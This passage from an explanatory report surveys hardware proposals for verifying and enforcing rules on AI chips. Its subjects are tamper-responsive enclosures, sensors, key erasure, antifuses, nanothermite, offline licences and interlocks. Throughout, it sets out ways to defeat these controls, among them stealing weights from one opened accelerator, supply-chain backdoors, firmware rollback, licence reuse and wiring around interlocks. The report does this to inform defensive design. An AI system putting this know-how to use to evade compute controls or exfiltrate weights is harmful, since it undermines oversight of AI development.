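Aarne and Petrie distinguish violations by how many compromised chips they require. Breaking rules on developing powerful models would take a large number. A few might be enough to break rules on deploying or fine-tuning a model (giving a finished model some further training), although doing so on a larger scale would take more. Stealing a powerful model might take only one.

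If a thief has opened one accelerator out of 100,000, a round of 300 inspections has a 0.3% chance of including it. Even if inspectors found it, they would probably be too late, because nobody can recall the copied weights. The risk of being caught later might deter an employee who expects to stay in the job, but it would matter little to one who plans to flee.

Designers can limit what an attacker gains from one device. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines*, written for an open-source security chip, count it as a success if an attacker cannot use secrets stolen from one device against the others. This approach works well for the keys that sign reports. If every accelerator has its own key, an owner who steals one can forge only that machine's reports and would need to steal many to hide a large training run.

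Model weights are different because every machine that runs the same model needs the same weights. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could encrypt weights before they leave the device and allow only specific other devices to decrypt them. A thief who copied the data in transit would get nothing useful. But each of the chosen devices can decrypt the weights, so a thief who opened one without triggering a response might get the whole model. To protect the weights, the enclosure has to detect the intrusion and erase the secrets before the thief can read them.

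A state preparing to leave a treaty could also open ten of its 100,000 accelerators to develop a way around the enclosure. Each round of 300 inspections would have only a 3% chance of detecting this. The state could then expel the inspectors and use the method on the remaining accelerators.

The time and equipment needed for each accelerator would still limit the state, but the sources disagree about how much. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. Petrie and Aarne think a state might establish a systematic process for disabling the protections, depending on its success rate and the cost per device. Ansari is describing delicate work inside the chip, though, and a flaw in the enclosure might allow a much simpler attack.

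### When the adversary helped to build the enclosure

Inspectors can recognise an altered enclosure only if they know what a sound one looks like, which is difficult if the inspected state helped to design it. Petrie and Aarne expect that states subject to verification may take part in the design and manufacture of flexHEGs, and that some might introduce subtle weaknesses. For example, a state could propose an enclosure wall that a certain kind of laser can defeat. It could also give the interlock, the component through which all data to and from the accelerator must pass, an electrical weakness that it could exploit under specific conditions.

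Someone who attacks a finished enclosure has to find a weakness and then alter individual devices, which no longer match the approved design. A state that planted a weakness in the design already knows where it is, and every enclosure contains it, including the ones in the inspectors' laboratory. Inspectors could compare all 100,000 enclosures with the approved drawings and find no difference. The state might also have chosen a weakness it could exploit without leaving a mark.

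Work on secure chips often treats attacks on a finished chip and tampering by people in the supply chain as separate problems. *ZTEE*, by Flashbots, a research group that works on secure hardware for cryptocurrency systems, makes this distinction. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added at the design, packaging or factory stage can spread through an entire production run.

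Comparing finished devices with the design can help if the design is sound and someone has altered only part of a production run. An attacker could change a chip's layout during fabrication, substitute a counterfeit, or add an extra chip during assembly, according to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for computing professionals. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive testing of about one in every thousand finished devices, with detailed imaging of at least some of them. If an attacker compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of selecting at least one for testing would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With only ten compromised devices, it would be about 1%.

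Aarne and Petrie would add other protections to make small batches of compromised devices less useful. Customers would receive devices at random, so a state that bought a tenth of the output would get only about a tenth of the compromised ones. Different organisations would make and test the processors, and representatives of each major bloc would watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie think these measures would make production a harder target than the devices already in use.

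Testing works only if it can reveal the change. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a malicious function in a chip by altering its dopants, the impurities that determine how its transistors behave. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the difference. An enclosure's walls and seals are made of larger parts and should be easier to check, but any sensor chips inside could hide the same kind of change.

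Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states guard against weaknesses in the approved design itself by working on a new enclosure together and making each other justify every choice, including any odd material or sensor. They note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and think similar flaws could be even harder to find in physical defences. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software meets its specification, but they have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure will resist every tool.

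Two blocs that cannot work together might each design an enclosure and place one inside the other. A state that had planted a weakness in its own enclosure would still have to get through its rival's. Aarne and Petrie accept that duplicating components adds to the cost, but hope that an increase in overhead from, for example, 5% to 10% would be tolerable.

Alternatively, each bloc could design the enclosures for the other's accelerators. The designers would have good reason to make the enclosures strong, but they might also be tempted to add a hidden way to damage their rival's machines. Petrie and Aarne compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, malware that subtly disrupted Iran's nuclear programme. They would reduce the risk by denying the designing bloc the access it needed to exploit a backdoor. That could be hard to combine with inspections, since that bloc would probably want its own experts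 to examine the enclosures.

The draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* says that researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. To avoid this problem, it proposes that each side use processors it trusts itself and compare the results. The two sides would jointly inspect only simple parts without computing logic, such as enclosures and the optical splitters that copy network data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a version of the proposal released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on guards, access controls and inspections to make sure that these parts are correctly installed.

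This approach favours passive seals and plain metal housings. A tamper-responsive enclosure needs sensors and a circuit to interpret their signals, and rival states would have to agree that nobody had planted a weakness in either.

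## How would the enclosure detect an intrusion, and what would it do then?

A tamper-responsive enclosure repeatedly measures some property of its walls or interior, such as the resistance of a wire in the wall. If the reading moves too far from its normal value, a circuit inside erases the accelerator's keys, disables the accelerator, or both. The flexHEG papers list several options for both detection and response but do not choose among them.

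The sensors have to react to an intruder while ignoring heat, vibration and ordinary work nearby. Mistakes are more serious than with a burglar alarm because the response may be irreversible.

### A mesh in the wall

One kind of sensor is a fine conductive mesh that runs through every wall of the enclosure. A circuit measures the mesh's resistance by passing a small current through it. The resistance rises if a drill cuts a strand, because the current loses a path, and falls if the drill bit joins two neighbouring strands, because the current gains a shorter path.

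Petrie and Aarne also describe measuring the capacitance of a conductor that winds back and forth around the enclosure. Capacitance is the amount of charge a conductor stores at a given voltage, and it depends partly on the materials nearby. A tool that displaces part of the wall can therefore change the reading before it breaks any wire. But harmless changes, such as a metal tray sliding past, could also affect the reading.

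Heat makes both measurements harder to interpret. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues warn that GPUs can reach high temperatures, which may change how engineers have to calibrate the sensors. Copper's resistance, for example, rises by about 0.4% for each degree Celsius, so warming a copper mesh from 20°C to 80°C raises its resistance by nearly a quarter. An alarm set to go off at a 10% change would then go off during normal use, while one set at 30% might miss minor damage.

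Engineers can put a thermometer beside the mesh and correct the mesh readings for temperature, or compare two stretches of mesh that should warm up together. But an accelerator heats its enclosure unevenly, and the temperature changes as jobs start and stop. Correcting for temperature is easier in the security modules that banks use because they draw far less power.

### Radio, light, heat and voltage

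A radio sensor monitors the space inside the enclosure instead of its surface. A small transmitter sends a signal, which reflects off the walls and components before reaching a receiver. The reflections form a pattern that depends on the shape and position of everything inside, so inserting a tool changes the pattern.

This method could work with walls that are not solid. Petrie and Aarne suggest a porous metal-coated foam that would let cooling air through. The radio sensor would check for changes to the foam's shape.

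The evidence for radio sensing is limited. Both the interim report and the 2025 technical paper cite a prototype and note that its developers had tested it only with metal probes. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, so these tests are weak evidence of how well the sensor would detect a glass or plastic tool. The developers also built the prototype for ordinary computing systems. In an accelerator's enclosure, fans, flowing coolant and expanding metal could alter the reflections during normal use.

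A voltage glitch, a laser or a source of radiation can disturb a chip without a tool touching it. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for all three, and for temperature and its rate of change. The thermal limits would have to allow for heavy training jobs, which can heat an accelerator quickly.

They also suggest distributing the sensors and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker could not prevent the response by defeating a single part. This would cause more false alarms. If each of ten sensors goes off by mistake once in 1,000 years on average, the enclosure will have a false alarm about once a century. Requiring two sensors to go off together would prevent most of these, but the enclosure would then not respond to an intrusion that only one sensor detected.

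### A key made from the wall

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can protect a key without power. It derives the key from tiny random differences in a piece of hardware, which even the manufacturer cannot reproduce. Chips often use differences between memory cells for this, but Petrie and Aarne suggest using the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall.

When the accelerator starts up, a circuit measures the mesh and turns the measurements into a key, which unlocks the device's other secrets. The device doesn't need to store the key while the power is off. If someone has damaged the wall in the meantime, the measurements will differ and the circuit will produce the wrong key. The accelerator then cannot sign reports or decrypt important data. Petrie and Aarne describe this as a mixture of tamper evidence and tamper response.

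Petrie and Aarne say that generating the key from the physical unclonable function (PUF) might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds. If the accelerator is already running, its key is in use, so damage to the wall has no effect until the next measurement. The enclosure would therefore also need active sensors. In principle, these could run on the accelerator's normal power supply, and the PUF would protect the accelerator when it is unplugged.

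The key is also exposed while the chip uses it, because it has to pass along wires and sit in temporary storage. A PUF that can generate many keys would expose each one less often, but data encrypted with one key can only be decrypted with that same key. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody could reach the wires carrying the key without first destroying the PUF.

Disabling an accelerator this way is harder than protecting its data. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if it needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware or finely tuned settings. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all of its devices, and that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. The keys that sign reports avoid this weakness if each device has its own, so an enclosure PUF suits verification better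 than enforcement.

### Seals, locks and cameras

Seals, locks and cameras can replace these electronics if it is enough to discover an intrusion later. An inspector compares each seal with its original condition and checks the footage. Petrie and Aarne would combine several such protections, so that an intruder would have to defeat all of them without leaving a trace. They expect this kind of enclosure to be simpler and quicker to build, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

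### Erasing keys and sending an "all OK" signal

The mildest automatic response is to erase the accelerator's secrets. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues proposes keeping the keys in protected registers, which are small stores inside the chip that need battery power to hold their contents.

If the aim is to prevent theft, Petrie and Aarne call for deleting all confidential data as well as the keys. An accelerator running a model has to hold the model's weights in usable form, so a thief could read them without a key.

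Someone also has to discover the tampering, or staff might put the compromised accelerator back to work and load new secrets onto it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that people investigate any accelerator that misses one. Smashing the transmitter would also prompt an investigation, because the signal would stop. The signal would need a signature so that another machine couldn't fake it. Erasing the signing key would then stop the signal automatically.

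Ordinary faults can stop it as well. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,000 accelerators, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day. Hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. If even a small share of such faults stopped accelerators from reporting, investigators would have many cases to check and would need a quick way to tell a loose cable from an intrusion.

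A company protecting its own models could send the signal to its own security staff. Under a treaty, the signal would have to reach inspectors from other countries, which raises a privacy question. Petrie and colleagues say in the interim report that no information should leave a device without the owner's permission and review. An owner could therefore withhold the signal, but that would prompt an investigation.

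### Disabling the accelerator

Erasing an accelerator's keys may not stop it from training models, so rules about future use need a stronger response. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues favour methods that are easy to manufacture, hard for an adversary to disable and free of significant new safety hazards.

They give most attention to antifuses. An antifuse starts as a gap that a high voltage turns into a permanent connection, the reverse of an ordinary fuse, which starts as a connection and breaks under too much current. Manufacturers already use antifuses to store data that nobody should be able to change later.

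The design would spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the accelerator and link them to working parts, such as the circuits that multiply numbers. When an antifuse changed, its part of the accelerator would stop working. Nearby capacitors, which store electric charge, would power the response, so it would still work if the outside power failed. Placing the antifuses deep in the chip would make them harder to reach. Petrie and colleagues think manufacturers could make the antifuses with standard processes, but want more research into whether anyone could repair them quickly and at scale.

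Antifuses have to be designed into the chip, so they cannot protect existing accelerators. For retrofitting, Petrie and Aarne suggest large capacitors that would charge during normal operation and, if a sensor detected tampering, release a voltage high enough to destroy critical parts of the chip. This requires fairly simple additional circuits and no change to the main chip. However, engineers would have to show that the surge reliably destroys enough of the chip to make it useless.

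Nanothermite, the reactive material proposed in the memo, destroys the chip with heat. A small electrical pulse would ignite a layer of it on the chip's surface. Manufacturers could add the material when they package the chip, without changing the chip's design. According to the interim report, the result would be unambiguous, and the damage might also make it harder for an adversary to copy the chip. But nanothermite could complicate manufacturing, and a poor design could be unsafe. In a large data centre, staff would work beside thousands of machines containing the material.

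The table compares the responses, along with the makeshift one that Petrie and colleagues suggest for early systems in the 2025 overview. The retrofitting entries for erasing keys, the "all OK" signal and wiping startup code are inferences from how each method works.

| Response | What it protects | Can it be retrofitted? | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing keys and data | Model weights and the reliability of signed reports | Yes, most easily if an added processor holds the keys | A false alarm stops work and may destroy unsaved data |
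| Missed "all OK" signal | Other data and later work, by exposing a compromised accelerator | Yes, with new firmware or an added processor | Ordinary faults cause needless investigations |
| Wiping startup code | Rules about future use, until someone restores the code | Probably, if sensors can trigger the wipe | A false alarm puts the machine out of service |
| Antifuses | Rules about future use | No | A false alarm permanently disables the accelerator |
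| Capacitor discharge | Rules about future use | Yes | A false alarm destroys the accelerator, while a weak surge may leave it usable |
| Nanothermite | Rules about future use, and perhaps the secrecy of the chip's design | The chip needs no redesign, but the material goes in during packaging | A false alarm destroys the accelerator and releases intense heat |

An enclosure could combine these responses, for example by erasing the keys at the first suspicious reading and disabling the accelerator only if a second sensor confirmed the intrusion. Waiting for the second sensor would save some accelerators from false alarms, but it would give a real intruder more time to stop the enclosure from disabling the accelerator.

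### What happens when the power fails

The sensors need a backup battery because the owner controls the main power supply. Without one, the owner could switch off the accelerator, open the enclosure and change what was inside while the mesh had no current to measure. The battery keeps the sensors working when the accelerator is in storage, in transit or disconnected. It can also run the clock that time-limited rules rely on.

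The battery could go inside or outside the enclosure. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues say that outside may be better if space is limited or the battery needs replacing. Staff could change an external battery without opening the enclosure, but it would be less protected and they could disconnect it by mistake.

Any battery eventually runs out, and the interim report specifies that losing battery power triggers the tamper response. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the memo from the same month, describes a similar last resort, in which a loss of power ignites the nanothermite.

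This arrangement, which the memo calls a fail-safe, makes the owner's hardware much more likely to be destroyed by accident. A worn-out battery, a loose connector or a long delay at customs might destroy an accelerator. If a data centre lost power for longer than the batteries lasted, every accelerator in it could be lost. Batteries of the same age might also fail within a few months of one another. With nanothermite, if staff cut the power because of a fire or flood, the chips could ignite when the batteries ran out.

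A power failure is less risky if it only erases the keys. Keys in battery-backed registers disappear when the battery dies, without any separate trigger. The manufacturer could then inspect the enclosure and install new keys to make the accelerator usable again. Erasing only the keys would not work for enforcement, because an owner could let the battery run down and then remove the parts that apply the rules.

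### How often would it go off by mistake?

The flexHEG papers do not give a false-alarm rate for an accelerator's enclosure. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues say the rate will depend on how engineers calibrate the sensors. They say engineers should test it thoroughly and make a low rate a design priority.

For illustration, suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators in separate enclosures, and each enclosure has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year:

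100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a year

At about two alarms a week, the operator can probably cope if each one leads only to an inspection. If each one disables an accelerator, the operator loses about 100 a year, or 400 over four years, which is 0.4% of the total.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that extra costs would become a significant burden at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required the system, and 20% if it had high-level support. By that measure, the operator could tolerate losing 0.4% of its accelerators. With a false-alarm rate of 1% a year, it would lose about 4% over four years. That would exceed the typical limit and approach the 5% limit for required systems, before counting the price of the enclosures or the time spent on replacements.

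The lower rate would barely disrupt a training run. Over 54 days, 16,000 accelerators with a 0.1% annual rate would have two or three false alarms, compared with the 466 interruptions that Meta reported. But each false alarm would destroy an accelerator, whereas Meta's engineers could restart the run after an interruption.

Larger enclosures would make losses less frequent but larger. If the operator sealed its accelerators in racks of 72, it would have about 1,400 enclosures. At the same false-alarm rate per enclosure, it would have one or two false alarms a year and lose 72 accelerators each time. The average loss would still be about 100 accelerators a year. But a rack has a larger wall area to monitor and would probably need more sensors, so its false-alarm rate could well be higher.

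These averages assume that false alarms happen independently. A cooling failure could push every sensor in a building past its limit at once. If such an event destroyed 10,000 accelerators once a century, the average would again be 100 a year, but few operators would consider the two risks equivalent. Engineers would therefore have to test both how often a single enclosure fails and how enclosures behave in a shared emergency.

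False alarms, like accidentally broken seals, can also help hide tampering. If an owner tampered with ten accelerators in a year that had 100 false alarms, only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine, and a response that burned the chip might destroy evidence of which alarms those were.

### Could someone set it off on purpose?

A rival state, an extortionist or an angry employee might want to trigger the response in a whole data centre.

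In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues propose a defence against remote attack: a self-contained response circuit, separate from the Guarantee Processor. The Guarantee Processor is the obvious target because it receives updates and communicates with other devices, but an attacker who took control of it still could not order the accelerator to destroy itself.

This is a good defense against a malicious command sent over the network, but not against an attacker who changes the conditions that the sensors measure. Someone who could interfere with a building's cooling or power supply might set off many enclosures. The interim report says that tamper sensors should not be open to attacks on this scale, but it doesn't explain how to achieve that. Engineers could set wide limits for heat and voltage, or require a sign of physical entry before the enclosure destroys anything, but either measure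 would make the enclosure less sensitive to a real intruder.

Separation also does little against sabotage built into the design. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might introduce a backdoor that disrupts accelerators when it receives a particular signal or when a timer runs out. A timer hidden in the response circuit would need no outside connection. The defence is to examine the circuit before installation, which is easier if the circuit is small and simple.

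An attacker could also stop accelerators without damaging them. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues says the Guarantee Processor could block an accelerator that does not install required updates, which might be due every three months. If an attacker destroyed the keys that authorise updates, or the authorities refused to sign one, accelerators everywhere could stop within that period. The interim report relies on standard methods of protecting those keys. It also suggests letting accelerators return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many can work together. That would keep small jobs running, but large training runs would still stop.

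A self-contained response circuit also makes maintenance harder. Engineers may find after a year of use that the sensors are too sensitive. If they can correct the settings remotely, an attacker might be able to change them too. If they can't, someone has to visit and perhaps open every enclosure, or the owner has to accept the false alarms.

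## What do the proposals leave to the chip itself?

An enclosure can protect an accelerator from physical attacks such as drilling, but the circuits and firmware inside have to enforce the rules. They must count the accelerator's operations, check them against the rules, check whether the licence has expired, hold the keys, install authorised updates and refuse forbidden jobs. If they do any of this badly, an owner may be able to break the rules without touching the enclosure.

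The proposals assign these tasks to different parts. CNAS would add a security module to every high-performance data centre chip. A firmware-only design would use the processors already in accelerators. The preferred design in the flexHEG papers uses a separate Guarantee Processor.

### Operating licences

Both the CNAS report and the RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues describe offline licensing, a version of the operating licence. The licence is a small file that can reach the chip by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection.

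Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out the details for existing chips. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs it with a secret key. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip uses it as follows:

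1. At startup, Secure Boot checks the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and that the serial number is higher than any used before.
3. It records the serial number in memory that the owner can't easily alter, then adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

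If licences didn't name a chip, an owner could run thousands of chips on one licence. If the chip didn't record serial numbers, the owner could use the same licence forever. The owner could also install an older, genuine version of the firmware that has no licence check. To prevent this, the chip needs rollback protection, which keeps a minimum version number that can only go up.

Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare that are suitable for recording used licences. If each licence used up one bit and 100 bits had to last five years, the regulator could issue a licence only about every 18 days. Longer licences are less trouble for the owner, but they let a chip keep running for longer after the regulator decides to stop it. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number and send it to the regulator to be signed. An old reply would not match the new number,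 so the chip would not need a permanent record of used licences, but it would need a new reply each time it started up.

An owner might also stockpile licences by leaving chips idle. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licences, they ask for signed proof that the owner has used the earlier ones.

This design has no enclosure, so the owner can reach the wires that feed the meter. Petrie would add several meters and have the chip discard its remaining allowance if their readings differed. He rates tamper evidence and tamper-proofing only "medium" in importance, below Secure Boot, rollback protection and protected memory. His main concern is cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips, and he expects most physical attacks to be expensive and unreliable at that scale.

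The security module that CNAS proposes would block the chip unless its firmware, software and any required licence were up to date. Owners would therefore have to install fixes for newly found flaws to keep using the chip. In the firmware-only design, an owner could keep using a flawed version indefinitely by not updating it.

A regulator can use a licence to stop a chip, but not to learn what the chip has been doing. CNAS relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) to report that activity in a form others can check.

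### Fixed sets

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. With fixed sets, a regulator could let a customer use chips in small groups but not join them into a large cluster. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would combine fixed sets with bandwidth limits to prevent unauthorised training, and would use offline licensing for rules about who may use a chip and where.

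In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for enforcing a set through encryption, the developer first declares which devices need to communicate. Each device looks up its approved partners' public keys, or gets permission and the keys from an outside authority. The device then creates a random session key, sends it encrypted to those partners, and uses it to encrypt everything it transmits.

For efficiency, each device uses one session key for all its partners, since AI training often sends the same data to many accelerators. But anyone who compromises one device gets the session keys of every device that sends data to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices occasionally sign a summary of what they have sent with their own private keys. The signatures would expose forged messages but would not stop the attacker from reading genuine ones.

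Limiting the number of chips in a set does not limit how long the set can run. If the chips worked equally efficiently, 64 accelerators could do in 250 days what 16,000 do in one day. Fixed sets therefore only slow down a large training run, and a regulator who wanted to prevent one would also need a meter.

### The Guarantee Processor and the interlock

The Guarantee Processor can apply more complicated rules because it can run new checking programs as the rules change. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and circuits for cryptography. Petrie and Aarne would also like it to be powerful enough to repeat some of the accelerator's calculations and compare the results. They suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, equivalent to one of its 192 processing units.

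The processor also needs trustworthy data. Because the interlock carries everything that enters or leaves the accelerator, inspectors could treat the accelerator as a black box and would need to know less about its internal design.

To enforce a limit on the total number of operations used to train a model, the interlocks would have to avoid counting the same operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The returned result depends on 3,000 operations. But if A kept only a running total, it would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. The interlocks would instead send a list with a separate count for each accelerator, and the receiver would keep the highest count it had seen for each one. At about 30 bytes per accelerator, the list for a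 million accelerators would be 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the accelerators normally exchange.

An owner could try to reset the count by saving a partly trained model and loading it into a new job as ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock could accept large amounts of outside data only with an auditor's signed approval or after a long delay. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the limit is 10^26 operations and the delay is three months. An owner would then need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations in ten stages.

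Some rules are harder to express as a count. A processor might have to infer from patterns of activity whether a job involves a forbidden kind of training, and it would sometimes be wrong. An owner who did not mind being detected could keep altering a forbidden job until the processor accepted it.

For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock on the network interface controller (network card), which connects the accelerator to the wider data centre network. These cards can come from different manufacturers, and modern ones often have their own processors and encryption circuits. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers.

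However, data can also leave an accelerator without passing through the network card. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators exchange data over NVLink, a fast direct connection, through switches in the same rack. An interlock on the network cards would monitor the traffic between racks but not these exchanges. The card could get more information by reading the accelerator's memory, but an owner might be able to fake the readings. One question Petrie and Aarne leave to later research is how hard it would be to fake a complete record when the network traffic is genuine.

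The Guarantee Processor also decides which updates to install. It could require signatures from a set number of approved parties, such as six out of nine, and more signatures for a complete firmware change than for a small adjustment to a limit. An update could change who can sign later ones, so a mistake in this part of the firmware could give control to the wrong people.

A permanent basic set of rules has been proposed to protect owners from excessive restrictions. Petrie and Aarne point out that if this version of the rules had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation, because the owner would have a right to keep running that version.

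### When the enclosure or the firmware fails

The table compares what could go wrong if someone opened the enclosure with what could go wrong if the enclosure held but the firmware was flawed. Most entries are inferences from how each arrangement works. They assume that any tamper response has failed.

| Arrangement | If someone opens the enclosure | If the enclosure holds but the firmware is flawed |
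|---|---|---|
| CNAS's security module with an operating licence | The owner may disconnect the module from the circuits it controls | The module may skip the licence check, or accept a false licence, until an update fixes the flaw |
| RAND's offline licensing | The owner may stop the meter or disable the circuit that halts the chip | The owner may reuse licences or run the chip after they expire |
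| RAND's fixed sets | The owner may take keys from one chip and connect other hardware to the set | The chips may accept outsiders as members |
| Petrie's firmware-only licensing | There is no enclosure, so the owner can already try voltage glitches or tamper with the meter | Any chip that can load the flawed version may run without a licence |
| flexHEG's Guarantee Processor with an interlock | The owner may wire around the interlock or steal the key that signs reports | The processor may sign false reports, allow forbidden jobs or accept unauthorised updates |

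An attack that exploits a firmware flaw can usually affect more chips than physical break-ins can. If a team needed a day to open an enclosure and alter the accelerator inside, it would need 10,000 working days to alter 10,000 accelerators. A program that exploits a firmware flaw might compromise all of them in an afternoon without breaking the seals.

Firmware is also easier to repair than the enclosure. The authorities can send out a new version, while a weakness in the wall may remain until someone replaces the enclosure. Requiring chips to install updates can limit a flaw to the life of the current licence, unless the flaw also lets the owner skip the update check.

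In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues call for more work on how to recover from a bad update without weakening security. Engineers often fix an ordinary device by connecting a cable to its circuit board, but a sealed enclosure is meant to prevent access that way.

### On the accelerator die or beside it

Designers can put the Guarantee Processor on the accelerator's die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits, or on a separate chip beside it.

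A separate chip is easier to audit, partly because it can be small and simple. Auditors could scan randomly chosen samples and compare them with published drawings. The same processor could work with several kinds of accelerator, so auditors would not have to start again with every new product. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and letting any two overrule the third, so that nobody has to trust a single supplier.

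But the owner can more easily disconnect a processor on a separate chip. The wires between it and the accelerator run across a circuit board, where someone with fairly ordinary tools could cut them and attach something else. If the accelerator works without the processor, the owner then has an unrestricted accelerator. The enclosure therefore has to protect both chips and every wire between them. Pairing the chips cryptographically would help, but it requires some support from the accelerator, which auditors would then have to trust.

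On a shared die, the wires are microscopic and buried in the silicon, so cutting or rerouting them would probably take a focused ion beam, a laboratory machine that can edit a chip's circuits. Because the chip itself protects the connection, the enclosure has less to protect. The factory also makes both parts together, which removes the risk of theft before someone adds the processor.

The disadvantage is that outsiders have to trust more of a secret design. Nvidia's chips reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small processors, including one with access to the whole GPU. New firmware might let one of them do the governance work. But an auditor who had read all of that firmware would still have to trust the surrounding circuits to run it properly and report the data accurately. Petrie and Aarne suggest a compromise, a separate block on the die with a published design. Auditors would still need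 some way to check that the block received all the data it should.

Other locations involve a similar trade-off. Many servers monitor their hardware with a plug-in management module, which would be fairly easy to replace with a flexHEG version. But the module is not on the main path for data, so the owner could more easily falsify its readings. A processor inside the accelerator's memory would have direct access to a model's weights during training, but memory manufacturers would have to build it in.

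The designs that are easiest to add and inspect therefore depend most on an enclosure. This matters most for agreements between rival states, because those states want to inspect the processor and expect the owner to be able to disconnect it.

### How the boundary determines what needs encryption

A smaller enclosure leaves more connections outside, within the owner's reach, so the chips have to encrypt more data.

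Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for Nvidia's H100, using a common method called AES-GCM. This combines a cipher, which hides the data, with a check that reveals any changes. The cipher takes about 50 simple operations per byte and the check adds about half as many again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so:

share of capacity = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

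An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs over NVLink. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting this traffic would take 6.75 × 10^13 operations per second, about 3% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting traffic with its memory, at 3 terabytes per second, would take about 11%. Encrypting traffic over PCIe, the standard connector to the rest of the computer, at 128 gigabytes per second, would take about 0.5%. The printed calculation for PCIe repeats the memory speed by mistake, but its result is correct for 128 gigabytes per second.

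The next table adds up these estimates for different enclosure boundaries. The rack total assumes one network card per accelerator, with each card running at 100 gigabytes per second.

| Enclosure boundary | Main traffic that needs encryption | Approximate share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator die alone | Memory, NVLink and PCIe | 15% |
| The accelerator and its memory | NVLink and PCIe | 4% |
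| A rack in which all the NVLink connections stay inside | Network traffic to other racks | 0.4% |

Enclosing the memory with the chip makes the largest difference. On an H100, the memory sits beside the die in the same package, so a fairly small enclosure can cover both. Enclosing a single server tray would help less than it might seem, because the NVLink cables in the NVL72 would still cross the boundary to reach switches in other trays.

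These are order-of-magnitude estimates. They treat each step of encryption as equivalent to one of the accelerator's own operations, but dedicated circuits might be more efficient. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues also gives about 3% for NVLink, using 60 operations per byte and leaving out the check for changes. If that figure is right, encrypting NVLink would exceed the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable in typical cases but stay within the 5% they allow for a system required by regulation. Encrypting the memory traffic would exceed both limits.

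Encryption need not slow the data down much, because the device can prepare most of the cipher before the data arrives and then combine the two in one quick step. But every message needs a new starting number. If a firmware mistake causes the same number to be used twice with one key, an attacker could work out secrets that the enclosure was built to protect.

Some network switches add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through. They can't do this with encrypted data, so they would need their own keys and probably their own enclosures.

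If full encryption cost too much, devices could authenticate a random selection of messages instead. The owner would not know which ones, so changing many messages would be risky. But the rest of the data would be readable, and a few changes might go unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne warn that the security of such a system would be much harder to judge.

### What confidential computing covers

Chip makers sell TEEs under the name confidential computing. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on using TEEs to record how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys built into the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start. A temporary key then signs any code or data added later. An auditor who receives the logs can check them against the signatures.

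In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version as an early release for a single machine with an AMD or Intel main processor. It did not yet support training across several machines or work with Nvidia's own Grace processors. The H100 could encrypt its PCIe traffic, with some added delay. Nvidia had suggested that Blackwell chips might also encrypt NVLink traffic but had not published details.

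Nvidia planned to extend the system to more GPUs, so an older product's limits may not apply to a newer one. But covering more GPUs would not by itself protect them against sophisticated physical tampering, and Nvidia did not claim at the time that the system could withstand it. Encrypting NVLink would stop an owner from reading data off the cable, but the keys would still be inside a chip that the owner could open.

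A developer could also run the approved software in the TEE on some days and something else outside it on others. The signed record would be accurate for the work it covered, but an auditor would need another way to account for the rest. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think this might be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the system. For international agreements, they would add tamper evidence and independent sensors.

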